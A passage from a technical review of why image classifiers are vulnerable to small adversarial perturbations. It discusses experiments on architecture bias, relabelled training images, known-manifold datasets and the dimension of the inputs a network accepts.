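Frequency reversal shows that perturbations can follow the data, but not that all orientations are equally easy to learn. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested whether they are, using artificial 32 by 32 grey images. Each image had a component of +1 or −1 along a chosen direction v, depending on its class, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 in every perpendicular direction. Because the noise is equal in all those directions, changing v is equivalent to rotating the whole dataset.

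For each direction v, a spatial frequency pattern, they trained several convolutional networks on 10,000 images. Apart from LeNet, the networks fitted nearly all the training images for every direction, but they classified new images well for only some. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, learned every version perfectly. So did a fully connected network with three hidden layers in a related test, as we would expect from the rotation lemma.

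Pooling was a major cause of the differences in accuracy across frequencies. A pooling layer that keeps one position out of every S folds S input frequencies onto the same output frequency. If the layer weakens the frequency that carries the class signal, the signal becomes harder to separate from noise at the other frequencies. When the team removed all pooling layers, accuracy became roughly equal across frequencies.

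Researchers can find an architecture's preferred input directions without training it. They draw many sets of random initial weights, compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input for each set, and find the principal components of these gradients. The untrained architecture tends to be most sensitive along the leading components, and networks also learned class signals most easily along them. For logistic regression and a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradients vary equally in all directions, so these models have no preferred directions.

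These preferences affect which predictive features a network uses. In one test, the team added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training image that revealed the image's class. When the pattern lay along the most preferred directions, a ResNet-18 relied on it and did badly on unaltered test images. When it lay along the least preferred directions, the network learned the ordinary image content and classified the same test images almost as well as usual. The predictive-feature account must therefore include architecture, which helps determine which of the available patterns a network uses.

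In the same work, the team also rotated real images from CIFAR-10. They expressed the images in terms of the preferred directions and reversed the order, so that content in the most preferred directions moved to the least preferred ones. Several convolutional networks still reached almost zero training error, but their test accuracy was significantly lower than on the original images. The team chose this rotation to produce a poor fit, so it may lower accuracy more than a random rotation would. They did not measure adversarial perturbations on the rotated images.

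According to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), Movahedi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a network's preferences at initialisation roughly persist through training, which they call the Geometric Invariance Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, perturbations against a trained network should still show traces of its architecture, even where the data determine most of the perturbation's direction.

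### Local filters and high frequencies

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* by Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) gives a more specific reason for such traces. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern cannot be narrow in both space and frequency, so a filter that covers only a few pixels must respond to a wide band of frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that, in linear networks, smaller filters shift more of the learned weights towards high frequencies.

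They trained four designs on CIFAR-10: a fully connected network, one with convolutional filters as wide as the image, one with ordinary small convolutional filters, and one with small filters that had separate weights at each position. The ordinary small filters produced adversarial perturbations with the most high-frequency content, especially in deeper networks. Small filters without weight sharing produced much less, so small filter size and weight sharing both seem necessary. This matches the two-pixel example, where the restriction came from using the same weights at every position.

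A second experiment hid a class signal in a chosen band of frequencies in both training and test images. Without the signal, the linear networks in this study were about 35% to 41% accurate. With a low-frequency signal, all of them reached almost 100%. Whether they could use a high-frequency signal depended on their architecture. Among networks with three hidden layers, accuracy was 98.47% with small shared filters, 54.73% with small unshared ones, 41.21% with full connections and 40.97% with image-wide filters.

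The frequencies that perturbations favour also depend on the dataset. Ortega Caro and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-100 but no difference between the designs on MNIST, which they attribute to that dataset's lack of useful high-frequency content. *Hold me tight!* found that the boundary on ImageNet was closest at low frequencies, even though those networks also use small shared filters. A filter's ability to respond to high frequencies therefore seems to matter only if the images contain useful information at those frequencies.

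Changing the architecture affected the direction of perturbations much more than their existence. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 had lower-frequency perturbations than a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy, but the attack still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images. High-frequency filters can therefore explain what the perturbations look like without explaining why small ones fool the classifier.

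### A full random rotation of photographs

There seems to be no published experiment that trains convolutional networks on photographs fully rotated in input space and measures the directions of adversarial perturbations. The closest is a supplementary test in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, which used random directions v for the artificial images. Accuracy was about the same for most of these directions, which shows that most random orientations are equivalent for convolutional networks. However, the images had no spatial structure for a rotation to destroy.

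The full test is practical on CIFAR-10, where the rotation matrix Q has about 9.4 million entries, compared with about 23 billion for 224 by 224 colour images. One would train the same convolutional network on the original images and, separately, on the rotated ones, using stochastic gradient descent without an adaptive optimiser. Any cropping or mirroring would have to happen before the rotation. L2 attacks would stay within the colour limits of the original image, and one would convert each perturbation r′ back to Qᵀr′ before measuring it.

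Three controls would help to interpret the result:

- A fully connected network, whose perturbations should turn with the data and keep their lengths.
- The same 3 by 3 rotation of the red, green and blue values at every pixel. With Gaussian initial filters, a convolutional network should be unaffected, because each filter connects to all three colours and can rotate its weights to match.
- One fixed shuffle of the pixel positions. This destroys neighbourhoods but keeps every colour value, so it also works with L-infinity attacks.

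On the original CIFAR-10 images, Li, Cheng and colleagues found that the gradient's share along the middle principal components was larger than chance would give, and its share along the leading ones was smaller. The table gives the predictions of the simplest version of each account for a convolutional network trained on rotated images.

| Account | Direction after turning back | Distance to the boundary |
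|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | Closer to chance, or concentrated in the trailing components | Shorter, because shared filters cannot suppress the off-manifold directions |
| Predictive features | The same excess in the middle components, if the network still learns those patterns | Similar if it learns the same patterns, longer if it loses the faint ones |
| High dimension | No particular direction | Changes only with the error rate |
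| Interference | New directions that depend on the features the filters can still build | Shorter if those features overlap more |

A pure filter bias would produce perturbations with high frequencies on the rotated grid. After being rotated back, they would look like random mixtures of all the original frequencies. This could resemble the off-manifold prediction, so the frequency profile should be measured both before and after rotating back.

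The main complication is that a convolutional network's lower accuracy on the rotated images could shift its boundary in either direction. The boundary may be closer to the images because the network makes more errors, or farther away because it never learned the faint patterns. Training the comparison network on fewer original images until the test accuracies match would reduce this problem. Even then, a shorter distance would show that the fit between filters and layout matters, but not whether the extra sensitivity came from unconstrained slope or from overlapping features.

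### Rotating the axes of a layer

Random rotations can also help test whether single units in a trained network have special meaning. Researchers often interpret a unit by finding the images that activate it most. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared these images with those that had the largest projections onto random directions in the same layer. The images for a unit and the images for a random direction both appeared to share a theme, such as a similar shape. They concluded that information about the images lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in single units.

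The comparison relied on people judging whether a group of images had a theme, so it could miss a moderate preference for unit axes. Such a preference might be expected because ReLU acts on each unit separately, which singles out the unit axes even when the images do not. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) reports that representations increasingly lined up with directions set by such functions during training, and that alignment was much weaker in networks whose functions treat all directions alike.

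Testing whether single units are special cannot explain why one perturbation grows and another fades. If we rotate a layer's activations z to Qz and replace the next layer's weights W with WQᵀ, the output is unchanged because WQᵀQz = Wz. The rotation also preserves the length of every displacement, so the gain at that layer and the distance to the decision boundary stay the same.

Comparing the change in a layer's activations with a randomly rotated version of that change can show whether an attack works through a few units. Suppose a perturbation shifts the activations of a layer with 512 units. If the direction of the shift is unrelated to the unit axes, the ten most affected units should hold about 14% of its squared length, as they would after a random rotation. A much larger share would mean that the attack acts mainly on a few units. A share near 14% would mean that it spreads across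 the layer, which is compatible with interference between overlapping features, but a shift in an unconstrained direction could give the same result.

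## Experiments with relabelled images and known manifolds

The direction of a perturbation is not enough to tell whether it contains a pattern that predicts the class in natural images. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested for such patterns by training a network on images whose labels matched the perturbations but not what a person could see.

### The relabelling experiment

The procedure of Ilyas and colleagues has five steps:

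1. Train an ordinary network, here a ResNet-50, on the original images.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and search for a small perturbation that makes the network choose it. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now count as a cat.
4. Train a new network, starting from new random weights, on these images alone.
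5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their true labels.

They gave each image a random target class in one version, and in the other gave every image of a class the same wrong target, so that all dog images might get the target "cat". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 tests in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

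| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, a network that relied on the visible content would score close to zero, because in training that content always came with the wrong label. It would call every ordinary dog a cat, for example. The new network must therefore have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in ordinary images and go with the correct class there.

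Suppose instead that the first network was vulnerable only because it had leftover weight on a direction that carries no class information in natural images. The attack would push images along this direction, and the new network would learn to predict the label from it. The new network would then do no better than chance on ordinary images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to published comments. It counts against the simplest off-manifold account, at least for perturbations of this size.

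The figures for random targets are less conclusive than those for fixed ones. Gabriel Goh, one of the commenters, pointed out that the perturbations can also leak robust features. For example, a feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the label, but the attack moves every image 0.1 towards its label, and a network could learn the visible difference between cats and dogs from this small correlation. Fixed targets rule this out because a dog labelled as a cat has a value of −0.9, which still strongly indicates "dog".

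Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network was just copying the first one, and showed that networks can learn from other kinds of mislabelled data too. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be recovering the first one's weights. At most, it copies the features that the first network uses, and these would not lead to correct answers on new images unless they predicted the class.

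To study transfer, Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the fixed-target relabelled images made with the ResNet-50. The more accurately an architecture classified ordinary images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. This link is stronger evidence for predictive features than transfer alone, which would be weak evidence because networks trained on the same task may share mistakes. Shared mistakes would not help a network classify ordinary images.

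### Perturbations that do not transfer

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. The attack looks for a small r that minimises

L(f, x + r, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x + r, y),

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class, and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same images from different random weights. The first term pushes f towards the target, while the second keeps the other ten on the true class. All of the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

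Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network that was not among the ten, and repeated the relabelling experiment, this time giving each class the next one's label. The last two columns of the table describe the network trained on the relabelled images. "Shifted labels" is the share of ordinary test images that this network labels as the next class, as it would if it had learned from the visible content.

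| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network | Relabelling: true labels | Relabelling: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, non-transferring | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, non-transferring | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring perturbations fool the original network almost as often as the ordinary ones, but a new network learns nothing useful from them. Therefore, some small perturbations contain no usable class pattern.

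The very low accuracy on true labels results partly from the method. The second term of the attack rewards strengthening any patterns that mark the true class, and Nakkiran's relabelling then attaches those patterns to the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues added a version with random targets, which avoids this problem because the true class no longer predicts the label. Accuracy in that version was 11.3%, close to chance, so the conclusion holds.

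Nakkiran describes the gradient as having an on-manifold part, which contains features of the target class, and a random off-manifold part. The construction is meant to step only along the off-manifold part. The results fit this description, but the experiment measures transfer, not distance from the manifold.

A toy problem in the same article produces vulnerability even though the data contain no predictive non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped the classification of almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had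 started to fit the wrong labels. To fit those labels, it had to classify almost identical images differently, which requires its output to change very steeply between them.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and clarified their claim. They had argued that removing bugs, meaning flaws of a particular trained network, will not remove the vulnerability as long as networks rely on predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. They did not deny that adversarial examples can be bugs, nor did they hold the dataset solely responsible, since some architectures might be unable to learn the faint patterns. They also found that Nakkiran's non-transferring images fit the trend in their own transfer experiment, since networks learn nothing from perturbations that do not transfer.

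### How common each kind is

Nakkiran had to add an extra term to the attack to get perturbations that don't transfer, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly find predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues found that this depends on the size of the perturbations.

They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and ran the perturbed images through four copies trained from different random initial weights. For each image, they measured how far the perturbation moved the copies' average output and divided this by the typical distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had changed class, while a value near 0 means the perturbation affects only the attacked network.

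When the attack could change each colour value by up to 3/255, 39.6% of the successful perturbations scored below 0.1, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Perturbations that exploit flaws of a single network are therefore common when the changes are small, even without an extra term in the attack, and almost absent at 8/255.

The relabelling experiment provides only limited evidence about the shortest perturbations, because its L2 budget of 0.5 is larger than the average distance to the boundary in the CIFAR-10 studies of perturbation directions, which was 0.30 or less for ordinarily trained networks. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. But a perturbation that only just reaches the boundary may depend more on the quirks of one network than a perturbation that goes well past it.

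Two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues took perturbed images and applied the kinds of small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. Ordinary adversarial images kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while non-transferring ones kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the true label 85.7% of the time. A pattern that the network learned from its training images should survive these changes, because the network learned it from images altered in the same way.

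They also used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At 3/255, the share of successful perturbations scoring below 0.1 fell from 39.6% to 16.2%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. When one kind of perturbation became rarer, the attack mostly succeeded with the other kind, as Engstrom and colleagues had predicted.

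The measure assumes that whatever the copies share comes from the data, but they all have the same architecture and could also share a flaw caused by its filters or pooling. The relabelling results make this less likely as a general explanation, but they do not classify individual perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They built training images that contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on these images gives some robustness. Because the training method and architecture were ordinary, the change must come from the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original images. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most successful attacks at 8/255 also moved the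 copies, which suggests that the network had again learned non-robust patterns from images meant to exclude them.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of pattern non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that these features are of little use to networks trained with a different kind of objective, and that perturbations hardly transfer between networks whose objectives differ in this way. It describes the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This makes them look less like general properties of the objects pictured, but it does not contradict the relabelling result, which concerns ordinary training with class labels.

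*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical datasets. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unperturbed test images on which standard networks do worse than robust ones, and attributes the errors to non-robust features. If this attribution is right, these features influence decisions on natural images even without an attack, which a purely off-manifold slope could not do.

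### The dimpled manifold reading

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* explains the relabelling result geometrically, without mentioning predictive patterns. Its example classes are cats and guacamole. The image manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet at height 0, and the network classifies everything above its decision boundary as a cat.

| | Near pictures of cats | Near pictures of guacamole |
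|---|---|---|
| Height of the ordinary images | 0 | 0 |
| First network's boundary | −ε | +ε |
| Height after the attack | −2ε | +2ε |
| New label | Guacamole | Cat |
| New network's boundary | −ε | +ε |

The attack moves each image across the first network's boundary and the same distance beyond it, which puts cats at height −2ε and guacamole at +2ε. When the new network trains, its boundary first moves to these displaced images. It then has to pass above the lowered cats, which are now labelled guacamole, and below the raised guacamole, which is now labelled cat. If it moves back by ε in each case, it ends up at −ε and +ε, where the first network's boundary was. Ordinary cats at height 0 are then above it, so the new network labels them correctly.

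Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel say that this does not necessarily contradict the feature-based explanation. The two explanations conflict only if the vertical direction contains no class information in natural images.

The geometric argument is incomplete, because the new boundary does not have to lie at −ε and +ε to fit the training labels. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the raised images from the lowered ones, with twice the margin. All the ordinary images would then lie exactly on the boundary, and the new network would have no basis for classifying them. The explanation therefore depends on the boundary first clinging to the displaced images and then moving only part of the way back. The evidence that boundaries cling to images in trained image classifiers is weak.

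Nakkiran's perturbations are a further difficulty for the geometric argument. They also move images across the first network's boundary, and Nakkiran describes them as doing so off the manifold. The argument doesn't require perturbations to transfer, so training on these images should also reproduce the first boundary. Instead, accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 2.5% and 11.3%. A defender could reply that all networks rely on the same few perpendicular directions, and that Nakkiran's perturbations avoid them. The defender would then have to explain why networks share those directions, and class patterns in the data are an obvious candidate.

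A direct test would repeat the relabelling experiment with attacks confined to either on-manifold or off-manifold directions, using perturbations large enough to fool the first network in both cases. Under the geometric explanation, off-manifold perturbations alone should teach a new network to classify ordinary images. Under the simplest predictive-feature explanation, only on-manifold perturbations should do so, because ordinary images do not vary in off-manifold directions. The test would be cleanest on artificial images whose manifold is known.

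### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset for *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated to make a 28 by 28 image. A program draws every image from a known list of settings, so for any given image, researchers can search for the closest one the program could have produced.

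Stutz and colleagues attacked small convolutional networks with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, which is large for photographs but common for simple black-and-white images. For each adversarial image, they searched the manifold of the same letter in the same font for the nearest point, which was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold therefore about equalled the length of the perturbation, and they concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at a right angle.

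This result is less striking when compared with what a random perturbation would give. For a given letter and font, six settings control the image, so the manifold has six dimensions out of 784. The distance from a randomly perturbed image to such a manifold would be 99.6% of the perturbation's length. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold with the span of 50 neighbouring images, for which the figure would be about 97%. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial perturbations point mostly off the manifold, but not that they do so more than random noise does.

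Their comparison of the two kinds of attack is more informative. In the second kind, they changed the drawing program's settings instead of the pixels, so every image remained a legitimate letter. These attacks also succeeded, though they were much harder to find. The resulting images looked like the same letter in an awkward position, whereas those from the pixel attacks looked like noise.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. On-manifold attacks succeeded less often as the test error fell, and the two measures were closely correlated. The success of pixel attacks hardly changed with the test error, unless the network had adversarial training. Training on more ordinary images therefore made the network less vulnerable to on-manifold attacks but left it about as vulnerable to pixel attacks.

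The off-manifold account predicts this result, because additional images on the manifold add no constraints in the directions perpendicular to it. The result is also consistent with the predictive-feature account, because if faint pixel patterns distinguish the letters, training on more images would not teach the network to ignore them. A relabelling experiment on these letters would help decide between the two accounts.

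Stutz and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. On the letters, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples increased accuracy, especially with few training images.

For real images, they trained generative networks to approximate the manifold of each class. Test error was still clearly linked to on-manifold attacks on EMNIST, but less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were not close enough to real errors. On small photographs of faces, most on-manifold examples were not very realistic. A successful attack through such a network may therefore not reveal an error on any image a camera could record. Photographs also vary in more ways than a short list of settings can describe.

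### Curves that do or do not cross themselves

Stutz and colleagues treated each class as a separate manifold, so they could not measure how close an image is to a real change of class. *When adversarial examples are excusable*, by Kindermans and Staats (2022), makes this measurement possible with 60 by 60 drawings of a single curve, where the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A list of numbers determines 100 points along the curve, and these points determine both the image and the correct label. An attack can therefore change the curve itself, and the program can recompute the label after every change.

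A ResNet-34 trained on about 66 million drawings, with none repeated, classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly. That training set is about 55 times the size of ImageNet. When trained on about 33,000 drawings, the same network reached only 89.35%, so the task is not trivial.

Most of the classifier's mistakes were on hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each drawing was from one with the opposite true label, measured in the numbers that generate the curve. Of the misclassified drawings, 53% were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 6% of all drawings. In many of these misclassified drawings, people also find the crossing hard to see.

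The table shows the results under attack. The pixel attacks had an L2 norm of 0.15, which made them barely visible. The last row used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | On-manifold, most effective size | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixels | 12.86% |
| With added noise | Pixels | 92.84% |

Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack, the largest 64 times as big as the most effective one, so their on-manifold result does not have the baseline problem of attacks confined to a few directions at a fixed length. Larger attacks did not work better, because they increasingly changed the drawing's true label or made the drawing easier to classify.

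The remaining on-manifold errors were closer to a real change of label than typical drawings, and they often looked ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable. Errors under pixel attack, however, occurred on both easy and hard drawings, including many with an obvious crossing.

Their explanation is that pixel attacks leave the manifold and enter regions that the training data did not cover. Adding noise to the training images provides labelled examples in those regions. This removed about 92% of the successful attacks, and the remaining errors were again mostly on hard drawings.

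Differences in the amount of noise and data explain much of the apparent conflict with the experiments in which training on noise gave little protection. Along any one direction, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 reaches at least 0.15 in about 3% of samples, so 66 million samples include about 2 million examples for each harmful direction. The noise in the 2014 control experiment was much smaller relative to the attack, though the larger noise that Sutton and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 did not help much either.

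The success of training on noise does not establish that the vulnerable directions contained no class information, because noise this strong would also make faint patterns unreliable and so discourage the network from using them. Kindermans and Staats built the dataset to avoid accidental links between pixel patterns and labels, but the two classes may still differ in faint ways. For example, a curve that crosses itself covers some pixels twice, which could make its image slightly darker or lighter. They accept that their results do not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, and that some of the remaining errors are far from any real change of label.

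In the noise-trained network, the perturbations concentrated on the part of the drawing that mattered for the answer. But when Kindermans and Staats split them into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, the off-manifold part caused most of the effect. A perturbation can therefore look meaningful to a person and still work mainly by moving the image off the manifold.

Training with noise is likely to help less on photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the drawings to 120 pixels a side, the most effective on-manifold attack left accuracy at 98.62%, but pixel attacks became more effective. Under an attack with the same average change per pixel, training with noise restored accuracy to 88.52%, compared with 92.84% at the smaller size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about ten times as many dimensions as the larger drawings. Photographs also have fewer labelled examples and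 less certain labels, since one picture may show both a dog and a pile of cherries. Kindermans and Staats expect that networks trained on a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still be vulnerable, though noise would protect them somewhat better than it does now.

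## Comparisons between more and less robust networks

Adversarially trained networks have decision boundaries that are flatter and farther from the images than those of ordinary networks, and clouds of perturbed images stay narrower in the networks' later layers. Comparisons like these can show that a geometric property correlates with robustness, but not that it causes it. Almost every robust image classifier gets its robustness from adversarial training, which changes many properties at once. All of these properties will correlate with robustness, even any that don't protect the network. Comparing more networks doesn't fix this if they all had the same kind of training.

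A stronger test is to change the property directly and then measure robustness. Researchers have done this for superposition in small artificial networks and for the direction of gradients in image classifiers. The most ambitious recent proposal concerns the range of inputs a network accepts, and its evidence from trained networks still comes from comparing more and less robust ones.

### The inputs a network accepts

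Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider every possible image that a network assigns to a class c with more than 90% confidence:

M = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of colour values. They call M the network's perceptual manifold for that class. It can include static that no person would recognise as anything.

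They hypothesize that M, the set of inputs the network accepts as a cat, fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it, so an attacker needs only a small change to make the network classify a dog as a cat. This is a version of the high-dimension account in which the relevant dimension is that of M, and training can change it.

To sample the set, they start with uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to increase ln p(c | x) until confidence passes 90%, clipping colour values to the range 0 to 1. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways.

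The first estimate is the participation ratio. If λ_j is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal component, then

d_PR = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j².

The participation ratio equals D, the number of directions, if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all of it lies along one direction. Directions with little variance add little to it. With a variance of 1 in 10 directions and 0.01 in another 990, the participation ratio is only about 39.

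The second is the Two-NN estimate. If μ = r₂/r₁ is the ratio of a sample's two nearest-neighbour distances, the fraction of ratios below μ in d dimensions is 1 − μ^(−d). Salvatore and colleagues sort the N ratios and fit a line through the origin, which gives

d_2NN = −Σ ln μ_i · ln(1 − i/N) / Σ (ln μ_i)².

For high-dimensional sets this is far too low unless the number of samples is astronomically large, so they treat it as a lower bound.

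For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with 94.78% accuracy normally and 0% under attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 and the Two-NN estimate was at least 500. For natural images of a single class, these values were about 10 and 20, respectively. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images.

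Both estimates describe how widely the samples spread, not the dimension of M in the strict sense. If a network's confidence in an image is above 90%, it stays above 90% after any sufficiently small change to the image. M therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The set of images that people would accept as cats also has 3,072 dimensions, because people still recognize the cat when faint static is added to a photograph. The figure of 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, which are a small part of that set.

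### Samples that inherit the dimension of noise

A more serious objection is to the sampling method. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so if the network accepts it after a tiny change, the samples will have the dimension of the noise regardless of the shape of M.

The reported figures fit this explanation closely. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, at CIFAR-10 size, and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. A rougher calculation puts their Two-NN estimates at about 460 and 3,460. These are close to the reported lower bounds of 500 for the CIFAR-10 network and 3,450 for CLIP, a network that matches images to text, at ImageNet size. By both measures, the accepted samples are almost indistinguishable from the noise they started as.

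When Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP with a nonsense prompt of random letters, the dimension estimates did not differ significantly from those for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". They take this as a sign that the images CLIP accepts match human concepts poorly, but the estimates would also be similar if the dimension were inherited from the noise.

The finding about ordinary networks still shows that a change too small to alter the statistics of noise is enough to make such a network confident in any class. But this is evidence about the distance to M more than about its shape. If the sampling started from dog photographs, an equally small change would produce accepted "cats" with roughly the participation ratio of dog photographs, about 10.

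Salvatore and colleagues repeated the procedure starting from natural images, but they report only the distance to M, not the dimension of the samples. Across networks, these distances correlated strongly with those from noise and were slightly shorter. This supports using noise to compare distances, but it does not address the objection about dimension.

Starting from the same noise, the most robust networks gave a participation ratio of about 250, so the noise alone does not determine the result. However, samples that travel farther can have a lower participation ratio even if they keep all their original noise. Suppose the search adds to each sample a random displacement spread over the same ten directions. Ignoring clipping, the participation ratio is about 3,058 if the squared length of the displacement averages 1, but only about 335 if it averages 50. Part of the reported link between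 dimension and distance may therefore come from the sampling method. One way to check would be to keep moving each sample at random within M until its position no longer depends on where it started.

### The ellipsoid model

To show why a high-dimensional set would be close to everything, Salvatore and colleagues replace M with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions inside the D-dimensional space. Its centre and the starting image are both uniformly random. The expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is approximately

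(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

The first term comes from the D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid. In each of them, the difference between two independent uniform values has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. In the ellipsoid's own directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance. If R is larger than √(d/6), the second term is zero.

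With half-axes of random length between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a 20-dimensional ellipsoid has an expected squared distance of 509, close to the 512 between two random images. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives about 11, while simulations gave about 50. The formula's value is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its short axes.

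The formula also shows that high dimension alone does not put a set close to random points. A full-dimensional ellipsoid whose half-axes all had length 1 would still be at a squared distance of about 468. The set must also be very large, and Salvatore and colleagues chose the half-axes to match their estimate of the volume of an ordinary network's set. Even then, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, more than 20 times the average of 0.30 that attacks needed in the dimpled manifold experiments on CIFAR-10. The model explains why a large set is relatively close to random points, but not why adversarial perturbations are so small.

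### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Networks that were more accurate under a standard collection of attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 had lower estimated dimensions, and their accepted sets were farther from random noise. The squared distance ranged from nearly zero to about 600. The table gives the participation ratios for some classes in four of these networks.

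| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Noise |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable for these three classes |

Even the most robust networks are far from the values for natural images. Their participation ratio averaged about 250, compared with 10 for natural images, and their Two-NN estimate averaged about 150, compared with 24. The samples resembled their class only where the participation ratio was low. Nothing in the sampling procedure favours realistic images, and the search had to move a long way from the noise to produce them.

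A good deal of robustness apparently does not require a large reduction in dimension. The network in the second row of the table withstands the attacks on 43.21% of test images, although its accepted samples spread over 45% to 98% of the available dimensions. This casts doubt on Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that robustness is impossible without such a reduction, though complete robustness may require low dimension.

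The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks than for ordinary ones. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at least 95% confidence, while robust ones give them 60% to 70%. A typical image therefore meets the threshold in an ordinary network but falls short of it in a robust one, where the search has to go further. Confidence can also change without any change in robustness. With two classes, doubling both class scores turns 75% confidence into 90% but leaves every label and every distance to the decision boundary unchanged. A fairer comparison would match each network's threshold to its usual confidence.

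Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold of 80% on ImageNet and found the same trends among networks with at least 70% ordinary accuracy. This accuracy requirement makes it less likely that robust networks differ only because they classify worse. But adversarial training could still reduce the spread of accepted samples and increase robustness without one causing the other. Testing the hypothesis would require a training method that reduces the spread without adversarial images.

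### Changing the amount of superposition

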